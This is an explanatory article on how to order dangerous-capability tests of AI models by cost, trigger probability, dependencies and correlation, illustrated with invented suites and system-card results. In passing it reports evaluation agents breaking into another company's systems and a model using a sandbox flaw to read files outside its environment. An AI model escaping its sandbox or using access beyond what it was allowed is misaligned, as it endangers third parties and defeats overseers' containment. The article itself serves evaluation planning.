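# How to order dangerous-capability tests when costs differ, some tests depend on others, and results are correlated

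## What a dangerous-capability suite is and when the order of its tests matters

In a dangerous-capability test, evaluators try to find out whether an AI model could help cause serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks, guiding someone towards a biological weapon, or doing AI research with little human help. The evaluators may work for the company that built the model, a government institute or an independent organisation. They give the model questions or a task, study its output, and pass the results to whoever decides about its release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that if a model turns out to be very capable at hacking or biology, its developer may add measures against misuse, such as making the model decline certain requests from the general public.

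Some developers tie these decisions to test results in advance. A 2025 call for research proposals from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, describes "if-then commitments", under which a developer agrees to take specific actions, such as pausing training or improving security, once a system reaches a capability threshold. A trigger is a test result that crosses the level at which stricter safeguards become compulsory. A suite is the full list of tests that evaluators could run on one model before the decision. Someone has to choose the order of these tests, which differ greatly in cost. Some cannot start until others finish, and a model that does well on one often does well on others.

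### The kinds of test, from cheap to costly

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) sorts tests for misuse into automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials. Automated assessments include question sets and agent tasks, which are worth separating in a plan because their costs differ greatly. In a question set, the model answers multiple-choice or open-ended questions, and software can mark many of the answers. This is usually the cheapest test in a suite. In an agent task, the model gets tools, such as a command line, and works through many steps towards a goal, which takes little supervision but a lot of computing. A typical agent task in cybersecurity is the "capture the flag" exercise, where the model must retrieve a hidden piece of text from a deliberately vulnerable computer system.

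In expert red-teaming, specialists act as adversaries and try to get dangerous help from the model. Their time is the main expense. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects that these exercises stop as soon as harmful content appears, without establishing whether anyone could act on it, and that they rarely include a baseline for what motivated people could do with ordinary web search. A human uplift trial provides that comparison by having one group attempt a task with the model and another attempt it without. The difference in performance is the uplift. Organisers have to recruit participants, supervise them and score their work, which generally makes this the slowest and most expensive kind of test.

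The ranking is a rule of thumb. A very long agent task can cost more than an afternoon with one expert.

### What the tests cost and how long evaluators get

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, reports in *Optimal stopping* that some frontier evaluations now require hundreds of millions of tokens (fragments of text, often a short word or part of one), while fast release cycles leave less time to run them. A single run is still affordable. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular, reports that runs limited to 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's own runs cost from under $1 for easier challenges to nearly $100 for a few hard ones. Evaluations become expensive because a reliable estimate takes many tasks and several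 attempts at each. At $10 a run, ten attempts at each of 78 tasks would cost $7,800 for one model in one domain.

Longer tasks quickly make testing more expensive. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent uses roughly thousands of tokens on work that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. Evaluators can cap the token budget, but the results then partly reflect the cap. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, one recent model had a time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds 80% of the time) of around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and around 4 hours with 50 million. No model that AISI tested could finish its simulated network attack "The Last Ones", which takes a human expert roughly 20 hours, with less than 30 million tokens. Evaluators can save money more safely within a single test, such as by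 stopping once the estimate is precise enough, but they still have to decide which test to run next.

Time limits testing at least as much as money does, especially for evaluators outside the company. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes access periods ranging from none before release to more than 20 business days. The longest period seems to be a category in the paper's scheme rather than an observed practice, because the paper also says that no company appears to have given outsiders more than 20 days. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluation organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three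 weeks or less usually lack time to design new methods or re-run tests that failed.

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, lists windows model by model: three working days for AISI with Claude Opus 4.6, eight days with Claude Opus 4.5, three weeks for the research organisation METR with GPT-5. An AI model compiled that list and its publisher only spot-checked it, so the single entries deserve some caution, though the general picture agrees with Charnock and colleagues.

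Evaluators may also not get access to a model. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that AISI would not get access to new models from either company. By October, a British minister was saying that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Evaluators also run short of staff, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that limited capacity may delay its measurements or make it skip some releases.

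### Two rules that turn results into a decision

How much a planner can gain from a good test order depends on how the results combine. Under an OR rule, a single trigger decides the outcome. A car fails its annual inspection if the brakes, lights or exhaust are bad, so an inspector who only has to report "pass" or "fail" can stop at the first fault. Similarly, an AI policy might forbid release under current safeguards if a model crosses the threshold in cyberattack, biology or autonomous research. If the model crosses the cyberattack threshold, the policy forbids release whatever the biology tests would show. A developer who also wants to know which safeguards to build next still has a reason to run the remaining tests.

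Under an AND rule, the danger exists only if every component is present. For example, a policy might count a model as able to attack a company unaided only if it can find a way in, extend its control across the network and carry data out undetected. If the model lacks any one of these skills, it doesn't meet the policy's definition, and the others don't need to be tested. The literature on testing calls an OR system "parallel" and an AND system "series", and real policies often nest one inside the other. Under either rule, a result is decisive if it settles the decision without further tests.

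An OR rule stops on successes and an AND rule stops on failures, which are less reliable evidence about AI models. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a success proves a capability is present, whereas a failure is weak evidence that it is absent, since a better method might have revealed it. Their example is a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one class of software vulnerability. With new supporting software, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when given several tries. The money an AND rule saves therefore depends on trusting failures. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that narrowly fails on the component skills might still learn what it lacks from material supplied during use.

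### Testing plans and expected cost

Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, a review of the mathematical work, sets out the general problem. Each test has a cost and a probability of coming out positive, a known rule turns the results into a yes or a no, and the planner looks for the strategy with the lowest expected cost. Expected cost is the cost of each test times the probability that testing gets that far, summed over the suite:

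expected cost = c₁ × P(test 1 runs) + c₂ × P(test 2 runs) + … + cₙ × P(test n runs)

An invented suite has three tests with independent results. A question set costs $2,000 and has a 10% chance of a positive result, a batch of agent tasks costs $20,000 and has a 30% chance, and an uplift trial costs $200,000 and has a 40% chance. Under the OR rule, with the cheapest test first, the evaluators always pay for the question set. They pay for the agent tasks 90% of the time and for the uplift trial 63% of the time (0.9 × 0.7), when neither earlier test is positive. The expected cost is $2,000 + $18,000 + $126,000 = $146,000. The table shows the same calculation for other orders and for the AND rule, under which testing continues only after a positive result.

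| Order | Expected cost, OR rule | Expected cost, AND rule |
|---|---|---|
| Question set, agent tasks, uplift trial | $146,000 | $10,000 |
| Agent tasks, question set, uplift trial | $147,400 | $26,600 |
| Uplift trial, agent tasks, question set | $212,840 | $208,240 |

Under the OR rule, nearly all the avoidable expense comes from putting the uplift trial first, and swapping the two cheap tests hardly matters. The choice of rule matters even more than the order. The same three tests in the same sequence cost $146,000 on average under the OR rule and $10,000 under the other. Clearing a harmless model under an OR rule is also expensive, because every test has to be run. In 38% of cases (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6) no test gives a trigger, and the evaluators pay the full $222,000 whatever the order.

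A testing plan is easiest to draw as a decision tree. Each fork is a test, each branch leaving it is a possible result, and each end point is a decision. Multiplying the cost of each path by its probability and adding the results gives the same expected cost as the formula. Ünlüyurt illustrates this with a rule in which the answer is yes if component two is present along with either component one or component three. For example, an AI model might be dangerous if it can take over a network from inside (two) and can also get in, either by finding an unknown flaw (one) or by persuading an employee to reveal a password (three). Ünlüyurt's tree starts with component one. If the model has it, the evaluators test component two next. If not, they test component three, and if that is missing too, they can stop without testing the takeover skill.

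That plan is an adaptive order, because the next test depends on earlier results. A fixed order is a list drawn up in advance. Under a plain OR rule with yes-or-no results, every adaptive order is equivalent to a fixed one. Testing continues only while every answer is no, so the planner can list the whole sequence in advance. The same holds for a plain AND rule, where testing continues only while every answer is yes.

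The mathematics of ordering tests is older than AI evaluation and comes from other fields. In fault diagnosis, the goal is to identify what is wrong with a machine or a patient with as little testing as possible. In database queries, checking several conditions on stored records takes less work if they are checked in a good order. Search theory deals with where to look next for something hidden. The theorems apply to any tests that satisfy their assumptions. The assumption that most needs checking is that test results are independent. Many of these studies make it, but it may well be false for AI models, which are good at many things at once.

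### What order can change

The whole table assumes that testing stops once the decision is settled. Stopping then is meant to save money, and the order of the tests changes the total cost. This suits a developer who needs a yes or a no and would rather not pay for an uplift trial when cheaper tests have already settled the decision.

Often, though, every test has to run, perhaps because the developer has promised to publish the full results or needs them to design safeguards. The three invented tests then cost $222,000 in any order, and the order affects only when each result arrives. Suppose they take one, five and fourteen working days and run one after another. With the shortest first, results arrive on days 1, 6 and 20; with the longest first, they arrive on days 14, 19 and 20. The developer would learn of a trigger in the agent tasks on day 6 with the first order and on day 19 with the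 second. Those thirteen extra working days are a lot of repair time when, as one standards director told NPR, evaluations feed into a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before release.

For outside evaluators, the more likely problem is running out of time, in which case the order of the tests determines which results they get. If access to the model ends after eight working days, the shortest-first plan yields results from the question set and the agent tasks, while the reverse plan yields only an unfinished uplift trial. Because days are now the scarce resource, a test that costs little money but runs slowly can move down the list. An evaluator who knows the closing date can leave out the uplift trial from the start, but one who doesn't has to plan for a halt, an event that ends testing without settling the decision, such as a containment failure or a sudden loss of access. After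 a halt, an OR rule gives no answer unless a trigger has already been found, because the absence of a trigger in the finished tests is weak evidence about the tests that never ran.

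## Writing down the decision, the costs, the probabilities and the dependencies

Before choosing an order, a planner has to write down the decision and the results that settle it, the cost of each test, the probability that it gives a trigger, which tests must wait for others, and which could stop the whole suite. Much of the information needed is public, because AI companies usually publish a system card with a new model that describes how they tested it. The table lists the main dangerous-capability tests from two cards of September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

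| Area | Claude Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Red-teaming and uplift trials; a 16-hour planning exercise; three automated tests on known weapons and two on novel ones | Four question sets on laboratory troubleshooting; four prediction tasks on novel design; two older tests, run for the last time; outside tests by SecureBio |
| Cyberattack | ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147, ExploitGym | ExploitBench and a newer in-house version, ExploitGym, SEC-bench Pro, SRE-Bench, Sandbox Bench; attacks on a browser and an operating system under expert supervision; outside tests by Irregular |
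| AI research | Staff experience with the model, measures of research speed, a general capability index, outside tests by METR | Five tests, from debugging real experiments to data-science competitions |

Both companies arrange their results by subject rather than date, so readers have to infer the order of the tests from scattered remarks. The order is clearest for the cyber tests on Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the level above "High" in its safety policy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further evidence. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of known software flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training, so the company built a new set from 20 more recent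 ones. Experts also supervised attacks on a browser and an operating system. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

### The decision and the results that settle it

OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability is an OR rule. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is also an OR rule. It is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons works more like an AND rule. The model must be able to stand in for rare experts, and Anthropic treated several weaknesses,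 including poor strategic judgement, as disqualifying.

These rules combine capabilities, but a planner needs a rule that combines test results, and there is often no stated way to get from one to the other. Mythos 5.1 exceeded Anthropic's benchmark for notable capability on both automated tests for novel weapons. Anthropic still concluded that the model fell short of the threshold, because it regards such tests as necessary but not sufficient. A planner who had counted either benchmark as a trigger would have stopped testing and wrongly concluded that the model had crossed the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi complains that it is also unclear what score would have crossed the threshold for the next Mythos model.

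Whether a result counts as a trigger can also depend on the scoring method. On a set of 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, OpenAI used 80% as an indicative threshold. Astra scored 63.33%, but it refused many questions, and counting refusals as successes raised the score to 90%. A usable trigger therefore includes the version of the model, the scoring method, the level and the consequence. For example, a developer could write, "If the final version scores above 80%, counting refusals as successes, general release waits for stricter safeguards."

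The strength of evidence needed also depends on the decision. OpenAI strengthened its internal controls once it thought that Astra *might* be at the Critical level, but did more testing before it said that Astra was. The August results were already enough to settle the decision about internal controls.

Some tests can be dropped at this stage because no result could change the decision. Anthropic may omit uplift trials for models that don't push the frontier, and spends less time on whether a model crosses a threshold if the matching safeguards are already in place. It also skipped a group of automated AI-research tasks for Mythos 5.1, since recent models had passed the highest human scores on many of them. Leaving such a saturated test in an OR suite is a problem because it is cheap and almost certain to give a "trigger". Any method that minimises expected cost will run it first and stop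 there, and the evaluators will learn nothing about the model.

A single OR rule across cyberattack, biology and AI research is a simplification. OpenAI assigns each area its own level and matching safeguards, so a Critical finding in one area doesn't determine the level in the others.

### What each test costs

Compute, staff time, calendar time and hazard all belong in the cost of a test. To put them in one unit, a planner can write

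cost = compute + staff + v × d + h × L

where d is the number of days the test adds to the schedule, v is the cost of a day's delay, h is the probability that the test causes a serious incident, and L is the loss if it does. An invented cyber test might need 6 units of compute and 3 of staff time, take five days at 1 unit a day, and carry a 1% chance of an incident costing 400 units. Its cost is 6 + 3 + 5 + 4 = 18. The formula assumes that tests run one after another, since a test that runs alongside a longer one may add no days at all.

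Running a test on more processors at once can often shorten it. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, the model predicts whether altered virus shells will assemble correctly. Each attempt could use one high-end processor for up to 24 hours, and Anthropic made eight attempts under each of five conditions. That is at most 960 processor-hours, or forty days on one processor and one day on forty. Work done by people is harder to speed up. The planning exercises for Mythos 5.2 that thezvi describes had 16 participants in each of two scenarios and a 16-hour limit, so they could take up to 512 hours of skilled work before grading.

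A test's cost should include only the money that stopping early would save. The 57 people whose scores serve as the human baseline for Anthropic's RNA design test have already done their work, so their time doesn't affect the order. The full cost of building a new test does count if evaluators would build it only once the suite got that far. When two tests share an expensive set-up, such as a simulated network, the simplest solution is to list the set-up as a separate item that must come before both. Otherwise evaluators would count its cost twice, or assign all of it to whichever test happens to run first.

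Hazard is the easiest cost to leave out, because most of the time it is zero. It was not zero when agents running ExploitGym broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks afterwards to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring. Estimates of h and L will be rough, but for a test in which a model writes working attacks, a rough estimate is better than leaving hazard out, which treats it as zero.

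### Where trigger probabilities come from

The natural starting point is the previous model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 relies on this comparison, reporting that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in biology and still had several of the same disqualifying weaknesses. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 started from the company's assessment of Claude Fable 5, noting that Opus 5 was not more capable overall. OpenAI's results for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, show that how well this works depends heavily on the area. Where the table gives a range, one end is the result for a version trained not to refuse.

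| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Virus-shell packaging (correlation with laboratory results) | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Coronavirus cell entry (composite score) | 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.45 |
| Effect of mutations on a human protein (R²) | 0.30 | 0.35 to 0.40 |
| Sandbox Bench (22 targets) | 1 | 10 |
| Irregular's FrontierCyber (226 challenges) | 34 | 86 |
| SRE-Bench (solved within four attempts) | 68.7% | 99.2% |

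Sol's scores predicted Astra's well on the first two biology tests but poorly in cyberattack. A planner who had based Astra's trigger probabilities on Sol's cyber results would have set them far too low.

Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer normally keeps the stricter safeguards for its successors, so the thresholds still in question are usually ones that no earlier model has crossed. Estimating the probability from how often earlier models crossed the threshold would therefore usually give zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction, gives (k + 1)/(n + 2) when k of n models have crossed the threshold. If none of four models has crossed it, the estimate is 1/6, or about 17%. But the rule treats the models as interchangeable, and newer ones are usually more capable.

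A score's distance from the threshold is more informative than a list of negative results. On the human-protein test, the best score rose from 0.30 to 0.40 in one generation, against an indicative threshold of 0.60, so the next model would need twice that gain. On virus-shell packaging, the score didn't change, and the threshold of 0.600 looks further off than the gap suggests. Gains can still come suddenly. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* relays OpenAI's findings that Astra was below the High level in AI self-improvement and that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached it.

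Scores also have to be comparable. When Anthropic updated a set of virology questions, the ranking of two older models reversed. Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, but on the new version Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic considers these differences unimportant, but a planner extrapolating from them would get opposite trends from the two versions.

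A forecast can correct for growth in capabilities between models, for example by extending the trend of scores against training compute, but nobody knows how accurate such a forecast is. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that forecasters of dangerous capabilities lack a track record and may have only a few more generations of models in which to build one. New algorithms or training methods could also break the trend.

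Even a perfect forecast of capability is not yet a trigger probability, because a test can miss what is there. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, put this into a formula. They place danger on a single scale and assume that tests never overstate it. If the model's true level is y and the threshold is y\*, the probability that testing reveals a crossing is

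P(trigger) = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y\* to y

where r is the sensitivity of the tests at each level of danger. With a constant sensitivity of 0.5, a model one unit above the threshold gives a trigger 39% of the time, and a model three units above it 78% of the time. If a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the model is one unit above the threshold or somewhere below it, the trigger probability is 0.5 × 0.39, or about 20%, although the probability of danger is 50%. Bova and colleagues admit that measuring these sensitivities accurately will usually be difficult. Their single scale also suits one area better than a suite that mixes biology with cyberattack.

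Expert judgement is often the only source for the trigger probability of a new test or an uplift trial. Experts can disagree widely even after using the model. When Anthropic asked chemistry specialists to rate the help they got from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it 0. The thresholds often rest on judgement too. OpenAI set the thresholds for three new biology tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and said setting them was difficult. Moving a threshold later also changes the trigger probability.

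A range shows the uncertainty in a probability better than a single figure. A planner might enter 0.30 for an uplift trial, with limits of 0.15 and 0.50, and later check whether the best order changes within that range. Experts should give their estimates separately from one another, based on what is known before any test has run. An expert who estimates the biology result while imagining a strong cyber result has included the correlation between the two, which the planner has to specify separately.

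### Drawing the prerequisites

The planner can draw the dependencies as a graph, with a dot for each test and an arrow from each test to any that depend on it. If two tests depend on each other, the graph has a loop and neither test can start, so the planner has to merge them or split one into stages. The planner also needs to label each arrow as logical, practical or safety-related, because these kinds of dependency affect the plan differently.

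A prerequisite is logical if a model without a component skill cannot have the full capability. Evaluators could test the full capability first, but they start with the component because a negative result lets them skip the more expensive test. Skipping it is safe only if the component is indispensable. Barnett and Thiergart stress that the argument fails if the model can reach the same goal by an unexpected route, and OpenAI saw something close to this on ExploitBench. Astra received the description and patch of one flaw and failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different flaw and used that to take control of the program, so a test limited to the first flaw would have recorded a failure.

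A test has a practical prerequisite when evaluators need the result of another test to set it up. In the browser attack, Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. The experts then asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The second task could not have started without the working attack from the first. Some tests only appear to depend on others. In one variant of its RNA design test, Anthropic gives the model eight scored reports of earlier attempts to improve on. The reports came from an older model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the variant could start at any time. If Anthropic had wanted Mythos 5.1 to improve on its own attempts, it would have had to run the basic version first.

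Safety prerequisites come first because the tests that depend on them might do harm. Evaluators check the isolated test environment before they put a model in it and ask it to try to break out. Before staff may use an Astra model internally, OpenAI now requires alignment evaluations, which check whether the model stays within its instructions and permissions. A period of restricted use follows. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise covers a review before internal deployment and isolation during training and evaluations. Such checks belong on the graph with their full cost and a trigger probability of zero, since they don't measure whether a capability threshold has been crossed. Each should have an arrow to every test that gives the model dangerous tools.

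The fact that A is easier than B doesn't justify any of these arrows. It means only that more models pass A than B. Suppose that of 100 models, 20 pass both tests, 30 pass only A, 5 pass only B and 45 pass neither. A is easier, with 50 passes against 25, but 5 of the 50 models that fail A still pass B. The results are correlated, since failing A lowers the probability of passing B from 25% to 10%, but a planner who used A as a gate would miss one in five of the models that can pass B.

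Astra's biology results are a real case in which the order of difficulty for people did not carry over to the model. Experts found OpenAI's questions on published laboratory protocols easier than its questions on unpublished ones. A scientist at the 80th percentile scored 54% on the published set and 36.4% on the unpublished set. Astra scored 41.36% on the published set, below the indicative threshold, and 48.44% on the unpublished set, above it. OpenAI suspects that the unpublished set is becoming saturated, which would weaken it as evidence of danger. Even so, if evaluators had used the published set as a gate, they would have cancelled a test that Astra passed.

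Barnett and Thiergart think some capabilities may predictably come before others, such as basic programming before writing complicated code with hidden back doors. They know of no good method for establishing this in general, and two capabilities may appear together because both depend on a third factor. If the planner can't explain why one capability is impossible without the other, the relation belongs in the joint model, which gives the probabilities of all the results together.

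### Marking the tests that could cause a halt

The last entry for each test records whether it could end all other testing. Tests in which a model attacks software are the obvious candidates. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, the model used a flaw in its isolated environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, but a worse one could lead a developer to withdraw access. It also helps to mark the tests that would lose most from an interruption, particularly trials that yield no usable result until every participant has finished. A mark and a rough probability are enough at this stage.

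### An invented suite of four tests

The suite below and its numbers are invented. The suite follows the OR rule, and its costs combine compute, staff, time and hazard in arbitrary units.

| Test | Cost | Trigger probability | Prerequisite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: short cyber skills test | 4 | 0.05 | None |
| B: cyber range, a simulated network that the model attacks | 10 | 0.40 | A, where prerequisites apply |
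| C: autonomous research tasks | 12 | 0.20 | None |
| D: human uplift trial in biology | 60 | 0.30 | None |

Running all the tests costs 86. If the results were independent, the probability that no test gives a trigger would be 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.70, or about 32%.

A is very cheap, but it has only a 5% chance of giving a trigger, because a short test of separate skills would justify stricter safeguards only if the score were exceptional. The evaluators use A's results to choose the tools and starting position for the cyber range in B, so they have to finish A first. If A gives no trigger, they go on to B. The two tests also draw on similar skills, so a model that does well on A is more likely to give a trigger on B. That correlation would remain even if the evaluators found another way to set up the range, which would remove the arrow from A to B.

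## Ordering independent tests by cost and probability of settling the decision

Suppose the evaluators do find another way to set up the cyber range, so that tests A to D can run in any order, and suppose the four results are independent. There are 24 possible orders, and one division per test is enough to find the best. The planner divides the cost of each test by the probability that it gives a decisive result, then runs the tests from the lowest ratio to the highest. With c for the cost and p for the trigger probability, the ratio rule is

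OR rule: lowest c / p first

AND rule: lowest c / (1 − p) first

The ratio is the average cost of a decisive result. A developer that ran B on many similar models would spend an average of 25 units for every trigger it found, compared with 200 for D.

| Test | Cost ÷ trigger probability (OR rule) | Cost ÷ probability of no trigger (AND rule) |
|---|---|---|
| A: short cyber skills test | 80 | 4.2 |
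| B: cyber range | 25 | 16.7 |
| C: autonomous research tasks | 60 | 15 |
| D: human uplift trial | 200 | 85.7 |

Under the OR rule the best order is therefore B, C, A, D, and its expected cost is

10 + 0.60 × 12 + 0.48 × 4 + 0.456 × 60 = 46.48

A is by far the cheapest test but comes third, because it has only a 5% chance of giving a trigger. If the policy combined the same four results with an AND rule, A would go first, because it would have a 95% chance of ending the testing on its own. The order would then be A, C, B, D, with an expected cost of 4.94. When all the tests cost the same, the AND order is the reverse of the OR order, so a planner has to know which rule the policy uses before calculating the order.

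### Proof by swapping two neighbours

Take any order under the OR rule and pick two tests that stand next to each other, i and then j. Let R be the probability that testing gets as far as this pair. Swapping the two makes no difference to the tests before them. It makes no difference to the tests after them either, because evaluators reach those only if neither i nor j gives a trigger, and the probability of that is the same both ways round. Only the expected cost of the pair itself can change:

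i first: R × [cᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) × cⱼ]

j first: R × [cⱼ + (1 − pⱼ) × cᵢ]

Subtracting the second line from the first gives R × (pⱼcᵢ − pᵢcⱼ). Test i should go first when this difference is negative, which happens exactly when cᵢ/pᵢ is smaller than cⱼ/pⱼ.

If a list isn't sorted by ratio, at least one neighbouring pair is in the wrong order, and swapping that pair lowers the expected cost. Repeating such swaps eventually sorts the list, so no order has a lower expected cost than the sorted one. Tests with equal ratios can go in either order. For the AND rule, the same proof works with 1 − p in place of p.

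In the suite, A and C are adjacent, and evaluators reach them only when B gives no trigger, which happens 60% of the time. The pair's expected cost is 0.60 × (4 + 0.95 × 12) = 9.24 with A first and 0.60 × (12 + 0.80 × 4) = 9.12 with C first. Putting C first, as the rule prescribes, therefore saves only 0.12.

The proof uses independence to assume that j has the same trigger probability whether or not i has already run. If the results are correlated, a negative result on i changes pⱼ, so the ratios need recalculating as testing goes on.

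Because the proof is so short, many people have found it. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues, 2021) traces interest in the problem to work for the US Air Force in 1956, and credits the rule to three authors who reached it independently in different settings between 1960 and 1969. *A General Framework for Approximating Min Sum Ordering Problems* (Happach, Hellerstein and Lidbetter, 2021) notes that people have rediscovered the OR version many times. *Optimal Depth-First Strategies for And-Or Trees* (Greiner, Hayward and Molloy, 2002) lists applications from earlier papers, including screening job candidates, competing for prizes on a quiz show and digging for Spanish treasure.

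### How much the order saves, and what a wrong estimate costs

Running the four tests from cheapest to most expensive (A, B, C, D) has an expected cost of 47.70, only 1.22 more than the best order. The worst of the 24 possible orders is D, A, C, B, the reverse of the best, with an expected cost of 76.10.

As with the three invented tests earlier, the position of the uplift trial (D) accounts for nearly all of that difference. Keeping D first but putting the other three tests in their best order lowers the cost from 76.10 to 73.38. Moving D to last then lowers it to 46.48. With D last, even the worst order of A, B and C costs 50.36. A planner can therefore order A and C by staff availability or convenience, but needs a very good reason to run the uplift trial first.

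Some of the estimated trigger probabilities will be wrong. Suppose B's true probability is 0.10 instead of 0.40. Its true ratio is then 100, so the best order would have been C, A, B, D, at an expected cost of 63.84. The planned order costs 64.72, only 1.4% more. The effect on the budget is much larger. The planner expected to spend 46.48, but the true expected cost is 64.72 because B triggers less often and evaluators reach the uplift trial more often. For a suite like this one, better estimates help more with budgeting than with choosing the order.

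A planner can also calculate how far an estimate would have to move to change the order. B stays first as long as its trigger probability is above 1/6, where its ratio equals C's. If the planner's range for D's probability runs from 0.15 to 0.50, D's ratio lies between 120 and 400. Every other ratio is lower, so D stays last despite the wide range. It would move up only if its probability rose above 0.75. The same check works for cost estimates, since doubling a cost changes the ratio as much as halving the probability does.

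### Decisions that need several triggers

A policy that is cautious about acting on a single result might require stricter safeguards only if at least two of the four tests give a trigger. This is an "at least k of n" rule, where k = 1 gives the OR rule and k = n gives the AND rule.

There is an exact method for ordering the tests when the answer is yes if at least k of n tests trigger. *Non-Adaptive Evaluation of k-of-n Functions* (Nielsen, Rohwedder and Schewior, 2025) briefly explains why it works. Let c be a test's cost and p its probability of triggering. If the planner already knew the answer was yes and only had to prove it, the cheapest way to collect the k triggers needed would be to run the tests in increasing order of c/p, which means running at least the first k on that list. If the answer were no, the planner would need n − k + 1 results without a trigger, and the cheapest way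 to collect them would be to run the tests in increasing order of c/(1 − p), which means running at least the first n − k + 1 on that second list. These two sets have n + 1 places in total but there are only n tests, so at least one test is in both. Running that test is right whatever the answer turns out to be. The planner then updates how many results of each kind are still needed and repeats the procedure with the remaining tests.

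With k = 2 and n = 4, the first set is B and C and the second is A, C and B. Both B and C are in the overlap, so either may go first, and the expected cost is 52.20. Ünlüyurt's review of the method prints the two set sizes the wrong way round, so evaluators who followed it under the OR rule would start with A instead of B.

The best plan for such a rule is often adaptive. *Max-Throughput for (Conservative) k-of-n Testing* (2011) contains a small example that, in the terms used here, has three tests and requires two triggers. The first test costs 1 and has a trigger probability of 1/2. The second and third cost 2 each and have trigger probabilities of 1/2 and 2/3. The best plan starts with the first test. If it triggers, the third test comes next because it is more likely than the second to supply another trigger. If the first test is negative, the second comes next because it is more likely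 than the third to supply another negative. The expected cost is 3⅚, compared with 4 for the best fixed order.

Evaluators who have to commit to an order in advance can lose more than that. Nielsen and colleagues describe a case with 21 tests of equal cost, where the rule requires 11 triggers. Ten tests are almost certain to give a trigger, ten are almost certain not to, and one could go either way. An adaptive plan runs the uncertain test first and then the ten expected to match its result, for a total of 11. A fixed order has to choose beforehand which ten come next, so it guesses wrong half the time and runs 16 tests on average. In larger versions of this example, the fixed order costs nearly one and a half times as much as the adaptive plan. Nielsen and colleagues prove that when costs differ, this ratio can come arbitrarily close to 2, and earlier work had already shown that it never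 exceeds 2.

A developer that clears a model might still want every result, to see which single trigger occurred and repair the weakness behind it. The "conservative" version in *Max-Throughput* covers this case by stopping early only when the kth trigger occurs. The plain c/p order is then optimal again, and it can be fixed in advance. For the four-test suite with k = 2, it costs 79.56 instead of 52.20, because evaluators run the uplift trial even when the first three tests have produced no trigger, so a fourth couldn't change the answer.

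### Rules that mix AND and OR

Suppose a policy requires stricter safeguards if a model either meets the trigger on C, the research tasks, or has the skills both to get into a network and to spread inside it. Testing for the first intrusion skill costs 5 and testing for the second costs 8. Each test has a 50% chance of finding the skill.

The depth-first method starts with the innermost group and works outwards. Inside the AND group, the ratios are 5/0.5 = 10 and 8/0.5 = 16, so the test for getting in runs first. The group costs 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 9 on average and has a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance of giving a trigger. The planner then treats it as a single test with a ratio of 9/0.25 = 36. That is below C's ratio of 60, so the group runs before C, and the whole plan has an expected cost of 9 + 0.75 × 12 = 18. Running C between the group's two tests would raise the expected cost to 20.20.

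Greiner and colleagues proved that this method gives the best plan for rules with one or two levels, whatever the tests cost. A two-level rule is either an OR of AND groups, as here, or an AND of OR groups. The theorem requires that test results are independent and that each test appears only once in the rule.

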